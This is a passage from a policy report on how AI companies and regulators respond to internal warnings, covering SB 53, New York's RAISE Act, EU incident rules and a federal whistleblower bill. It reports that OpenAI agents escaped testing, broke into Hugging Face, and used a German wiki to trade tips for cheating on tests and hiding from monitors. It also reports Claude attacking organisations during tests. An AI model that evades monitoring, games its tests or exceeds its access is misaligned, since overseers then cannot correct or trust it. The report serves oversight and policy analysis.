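But publicity usually comes late, and it tends to produce action on whatever the public has seen. Microsoft blocked the prompts that Shane Jones had listed. In response to the 2017 reports about Robodebt, the Australian government improved its letters but did not change the calculation.

Independent investigators have a mixed record. In the Netherlands, an advisory committee persuaded the government to start compensating parents, although the committee had never seen Palmen's memo. In Australia, the Ombudsman's 2017 report prolonged the scheme because it relied on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful. Vaughan found that NASA's outside safety regulators similarly heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already defined it as serious. Independence therefore seems to help when investigators can find the evidence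 for themselves, and can do harm otherwise.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, as well as METR and Redwood Research (OpenAI, 2026). All three arrived after the harm, so they could explain the delay but not shorten it. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators permanent access, which might shorten future delays, but much will depend on whether evaluators can publish what they find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria and found that none had committed to letting outside evaluators report without interference.

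The claim that reversibility speeds up responses is supported by good reasoning and one good example, OpenAI's withdrawal of an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. But that case also drew a lot of publicity, so we can't tell from it how quickly OpenAI would have acted without that attention.

Most of the evidence on authority to halt work comes from cases where that authority was missing or unclear. A NASA engineer told investigators after the Challenger accident that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but "I'm not of that grade structure". In September 2026, OpenAI's staff took about two hours longer than the rules allowed to stop a model that had escaped, partly because they were unsure whether stopping it was up to them. People who have the authority may still not use it, and OpenAI's Control Room speeds up only the steps after a person or a monitoring system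 has decided to stop.

Giving each report a named owner addresses the problem Schelling described, in which everyone leaves a danger to somebody else. Soltes quotes an example from ADT, a security systems company. Over two years its hotline received more than seven calls about the same theft of company assets, and nobody investigated them properly or told other departments. ADT's forensic audit manager put the loss at more than $100,000 and thought it might have been only $7,000 if someone had followed up the first call. This is one manager's estimate, but the mechanism is plausible. AI companies had done little to assign ownership by 2025. Nine of the 12 policies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored 25 per cent or less for saying who owned each risk. OpenAI promised clearer ownership after the break-in.

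Of the ways to speed up a response, a direct route to the board has the weakest evidence. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI's board pressed executives about security after he sent it his memo, but he also says the company gave him a formal warning for sending it. Shane Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to a regulator on the same day, and his letters became public immediately, so nobody can tell which letter worked. The best argument for a direct route comes from NASA, where doubts disappeared from the review as it passed up through the managers. A board that reads only summaries will probably have the same problem, even if its committees are well designed. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI a score of 90 per cent for its internal safety advisory group the year before its staff let the June test continue.

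### The cost of stopping too readily

All these measures make it easier to stop, and some stops will be mistakes. An organisation can stop much more readily if it can stop one thing at a time, because each mistake then disrupts less work. Suppose a company starts 5,000 test runs a day and its monitoring wrongly flags one in 1,000, or five a day. If staff can clear four of these false alarms within half an hour and must pause the other run until they understand it, the company loses part of one run each day. If every uncleared alarm stopped all the company's testing, it would hardly test anything, and managers would soon look for ways round the rule.

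Even a justified stop can delay useful work. Help Net Security reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's tighter security had caused significant costs and delays, and that many research jobs were still waiting to move to safer systems. OpenAI prioritized moving its safety research, which suggests that the pause had delayed that work too. In November OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases, but argued that the extra confidence was worth it. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not published how many false alerts have led it to stop a job.

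The people who order a stop do not always bear its cost. When the Dutch benefits office stopped the childcare allowance of about 300 parents as a precaution against fraud, this cost the office little because the state kept the money while officials investigated, but the parents still had to pay for childcare.

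## Laws that protect reporters and set deadlines

A law can forbid retaliation against a person who gives an internal warning, require the organisation to answer that person, or require it to notify a public authority. The duties to answer and notify usually come with deadlines, but a ban on retaliation does not. An organisation can meet all of those deadlines while the danger continues.

The deadlines also start at different times. The deadline for answering an employee starts when the employee gives a warning, but the deadline for notifying an authority usually starts when the company discovers an incident, which may be much later. OpenAI would have met a 15-day limit after the Hugging Face break-in, because it traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July 2026 and announced this the next day. Its staff had first seen agents on the internet without permission about eight weeks earlier.

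### Whom and what California's SB 53 covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* describes it as the first US state law with protections for AI whistleblowers. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and a California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch".

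The full text of SB 53 is in AGORA's archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The act is about *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

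- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision
- escape the control of its developer or user

Many serious warnings at AI companies fall outside this definition. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people and wounded 27, which is below the threshold, and the listed conduct doesn't include gun violence by a user. Meta's safety staff were worried about harm to many children, but that harm would not come from a single incident of a listed kind. Warnings about OpenAI's agents come closest to meeting the definition, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision. An employee would still need reasonable grounds to think that mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage could follow.

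The special protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of *critical safety incidents*, which the act requires companies to report. A member of a safety team would presumably qualify, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably would not have. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report lawbreaking, including breaches of SB 53. The biggest gap is therefore for employees outside the covered roles who report a danger that breaks no law.

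SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention journalists. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and technology companies raised concerns anonymously through the press, a route the act does not protect.

The burden of proof is fairly favourable to a covered employee who sues over retaliation. OpenAI denies that it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for sending the board a memo about security. In a similar dispute today, a covered employee would have to show that the warning was probably a contributing factor in the firing. The company would then need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have fired the employee anyway. A court can also temporarily halt the punishment, and its order stays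 in force during an appeal.

### The internal channel and the incident reports

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the reporter monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

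The monthly update improves on OpenAI's published policy, which gave no number of days for concerns about AI safety. But a company could report every month only that it was still investigating. The quarterly summary may also come too late, although a company can tell its directors sooner. If a company sends a summary every three months, directors see a new report after about 45 days on average. That is roughly the time between the first sighting of OpenAI's agents on the internet and the intrusion at Hugging Face.

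Staff may also doubt promises of anonymity. AIWI lists a report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to identify employees who could have leaked information to the press. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm them. Leaking to the press is different from using an internal channel, but an employee who has heard of such a tool may not trust either to keep them anonymous.

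The duty to tell an authority applies to four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

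Only the fourth can apply before anyone outside the company is harmed, which makes it the closest thing in the act to an early warning. But it applies only if the developer itself decides that the risk has risen materially.

A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally, normally every three months. These summaries are useful because an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

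Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty applies only to large developers.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. The act has no whistleblower section like California's, and it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

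The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The specific deadlines for these models come from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, instead attributes deadlines of 15 days and two days to the article of the Act that contains the reporting requirement.

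The EU's whistleblower directive, which requires recipients to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It applies to far more people than SB 53 because it doesn't depend on the size of the disaster or the reporter's job, but the report has to be about a breach of the law.

The directive also gives its deadlines some force that California's monthly update lacks, because an authority that does nothing risks public disclosure. Someone who has reported to an authority may go public, with protection, if no appropriate action follows within three months, or six in justified cases.

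| Rule | Deadline | Clock starts | Recipient | Maximum penalty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Yes |
| SB 53, imminent danger | 24 hours | Discovery of the danger | Police or another suitable authority | The same | Yes |
| SB 53, internal reports | Monthly updates | The employee's report | The employee | No set fine; employees can sue | Yes |
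| RAISE Act | 72 hours | The company determines that an incident has occurred | New York's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | No exact moment | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days | The company learns that its model was involved | The AI Office | None of its own | Yes, for companies that signed |
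| EU whistleblower directive | 7 days to acknowledge, then 3 months for feedback | Receipt, then acknowledgement | The reporter | Set by each member state | Yes |

The incident deadlines all depend on what the company has found out or concluded. Investigating a strange event quickly makes the deadline start sooner, and it may never start if the company leaves the event unexplained. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that agents passing each other messages were part of a test, and a company that reaches such a conclusion has no incident to report. The EU's looser wording may therefore be harder to evade than California's 15-day deadline, because a regulator can ask whether the company should have understood the event sooner.

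### The federal whistleblower bill

No federal law specifically protects AI company staff who warn of a danger. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap. The bill has support from both parties and from several whistleblower groups.

The proposed federal law would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that they could report a security weakness that might let someone, including a foreign power, steal AI technology. They could also report an "AI violation", which includes breaches of federal law and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety.

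Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign theft would closely fit the category of security weaknesses. The wording on failure to respond matters even more for delayed action, because an employee could report the delay itself without showing that the original danger broke a law. It might have protected the two OpenAI employees who complained about unmonitored tests. People could argue at length about what counts as an appropriate response, but courts regularly handle similar questions about employers' conduct.

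The bill would only ban retaliation, and people would have six years to bring a claim. It would not require a company to answer a warning or report it to anyone, and it offers no rewards like those the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a measure without the usual debate and vote unless a senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in early November. If Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

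### The German wiki incident

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began writing on DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for programmers that anyone could edit. The agents were only supposed to read websites. According to Nolan, they used the site to exchange tips for cheating on the tests OpenAI had set them and for hiding their behaviour from the people monitoring them.

Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety nonprofit, discovered the activity in late August and published their findings on 4 September. Press accounts of their count range from 14,666 edits (EFE, *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*) to roughly 18,000 posts, including about 1,000 on other sites (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

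The date OpenAI found out matters more than the number of edits. SiliconANGLE reports that visitors browsing as a person would first appeared from OpenAI's network on 21 June, and that the editing stopped the next day. EFE dates the last activity to 2 July, so a few agents may have continued. The researchers concluded that OpenAI employees had probably found the agents and shut them down.

If so, OpenAI reduced the danger within about a day of seeing it, much faster than it responded to other signals that summer. But it would also mean that somebody at the company knew, six days before the alert of 27 June, that agents were using an outside website to pass each other messages. If the on-call staff had known about the wiki, they would have had good reason to doubt that the messages they found on an internal server were just part of one test. OpenAI has not said who the visitors were or what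 they did with the information.

The public found out 75 days after those first visits. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept the incident quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to say nothing.

OpenAI disputed part of this. "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false," a spokesperson said, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. The statement denies only that lawyers discouraged the investigation, so it could be true even if executives had asked staff not to talk. The spokesperson also said that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report on it.

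The next day OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wikis as message boards. It argued that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour*, 2026). In the past it had treated misalignment as a research question and described examples in its technical publications. It later said that the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported (The Business Times, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*).

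This argument has some merit, since researchers see models cheat on tests very often and nobody expects a press release each time. But these agents had left thousands of posts on somebody else's website, and a volunteer moderator had begun deleting them in June. OpenAI did not need an industry standard in order to write to the site's owner and apologise.

### Whether the law required a report

US law probably did not apply. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the US so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". Nobody died, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. A lawyer could argue that the events fit California's category for deceptive models, because the agents were sharing advice on hiding from their monitors. But the lawyer would have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk,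 and OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to find answers to test questions.

In Europe, the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. If the report arrived in June or July, OpenAI was telling European regulators about the incident while keeping it from the public. If it arrived after the press began asking questions, OpenAI would struggle to show that it had reported without undue delay, assuming the law required a report at all.

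Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The Commission's on-the-record statement is stronger evidence, and it indicates that a report existed by 7 September. Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI did not file it on time.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit either category neatly. Filing a report therefore does not prove that OpenAI was required to file one. A company under scrutiny may sensibly report an event it thinks the law does not cover.

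A second case suggests that OpenAI interprets the duty fairly narrowly. On 11 September, independent researchers reported that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

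That uncertainty will affect future incidents too. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that later ones may not be. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, January 2026) had criticised the Commission's draft guidelines for a separate reporting duty, which covers AI in high-risk settings such as critical infrastructure. The draft assumed that one system causes one incident through one event. On the wiki, thousands of agents made thousands of small edits over several weeks, and hardly any single edit would have been worth reporting.

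### The planned European investigations

In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. By 1 September it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, EFE reported. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model attacked three organisations during tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November.

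On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies. The proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The investigations are so far just planned, and nobody has found that either company broke the law.

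Both companies may argue that the Act does not apply because the models were still in testing. The Act contains exemptions for research, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

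This reading is reasonable, since a company can hardly call an attack on somebody else's servers internal research. But the rules would then begin to apply only once the agents were out, when warnings had lost their best chance to prevent harm. Bloomberg's sources mentioned a different theory, that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during the companies' internal research. If the Commission can establish that, it could ask what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June and why the tests continued. Fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover would also give both companies a strong reason to answer fully.

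### What the authorities have published

There are very few official figures on how often companies or employees use these channels. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual totals for incidents, and the state's attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. The Commission has confirmed receiving reports on the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, which shows that companies use the channel but not how often.

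California's totals will be hard to interpret at first. A low number of incidents could mean that few happened, that companies read the definitions narrowly, or that companies failed to notice incidents. The number of employee reports will be hard to interpret too, because people who fear retaliation stay silent. The figures would be more useful for measuring delay if they included the time from an employee's first warning to the company's first precaution, but the act does not require that.

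Until then, outsiders depend on the companies for most of what they learn about lesser incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI systems break out of their limits. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, OpenAI tries to make its own reporting decisions more consistent.

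The framework fills part of the gap in the law, because it covers behaviour that has harmed nobody. But technical staff decide which employee-flagged cases become public, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI's targets of six and 12 business days also do not apply to complex cases, which are likely to include the most serious ones. One of the first six cases OpenAI published dated from October 2025, 11 months earlier. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company is working on ways to report incidents to the US government and wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

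### Objections to wider duties

A law that clearly covered the wiki would also cover many less interesting events, and companies would have a reason to report everything to avoid a fine. Regulators could then miss the reports that matter. But they do not have to treat every report alike. Suppose 20 companies each send 100 short notices a year about models that broke a restriction and affected somebody else's system.

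| What the regulator does | Hours a year | Full-time staff (1,700 hours each) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all 2,000 notices for half an hour each | 1,000 | Less than 1 |
| Reads them all and spends 40 hours on one in 20 | 5,000 | About 3 |
| Spends 40 hours on every notice | 80,000 | About 47 |

A small team could handle brief notices and a few full investigations if its staff could recognise the dangerous cases within half an hour. That takes technical skill, and people who have it can earn far more at the companies they would be regulating. The Commission has partly dealt with this by drawing on a panel of outside scientists, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. California gave the job to an emergency office, which presumably has much less experience with deceptive AI models than with earthquakes and wildfires. Requiring reports could even do harm if too few staff can understand them,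 because a company that has filed one can claim that the authorities knew about the danger.

Short deadlines can also produce poor reports. Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. Three days after a break-in, a company may not know which model was responsible. The usual solution is a brief first notice followed by a fuller report. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report, and the EU code asks for follow-up reports.

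Companies also object that reports could reveal trade secrets or show attackers where a system is weak. This justifies keeping some details from the public, but it is a weak reason not to tell a regulator. SB 53 exempts incident reports and employees' reports from California's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports to other parts of government. This secrecy also prevents journalists and outside researchers from checking whether the office acted on what it received.

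The size of the penalties affects all of these objections. A company with $10 billion in revenue would risk a penalty of at most $1 million, or 0.01 per cent of its revenue, for failing to report an incident in California. In the EU it could face a fine of $300 million. California's penalty is probably too small to cause many defensive reports, or to persuade executives to report something that might delay a major release. Executives would probably worry more about bad publicity, which confidential reports do not create.

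Incident reports under SB 53 go to public authorities, but the people whose systems an AI agent has damaged need the information most urgently. A short message to DseWiki's moderators in June would have revealed no trade secrets and would not have had to go through a regulator.
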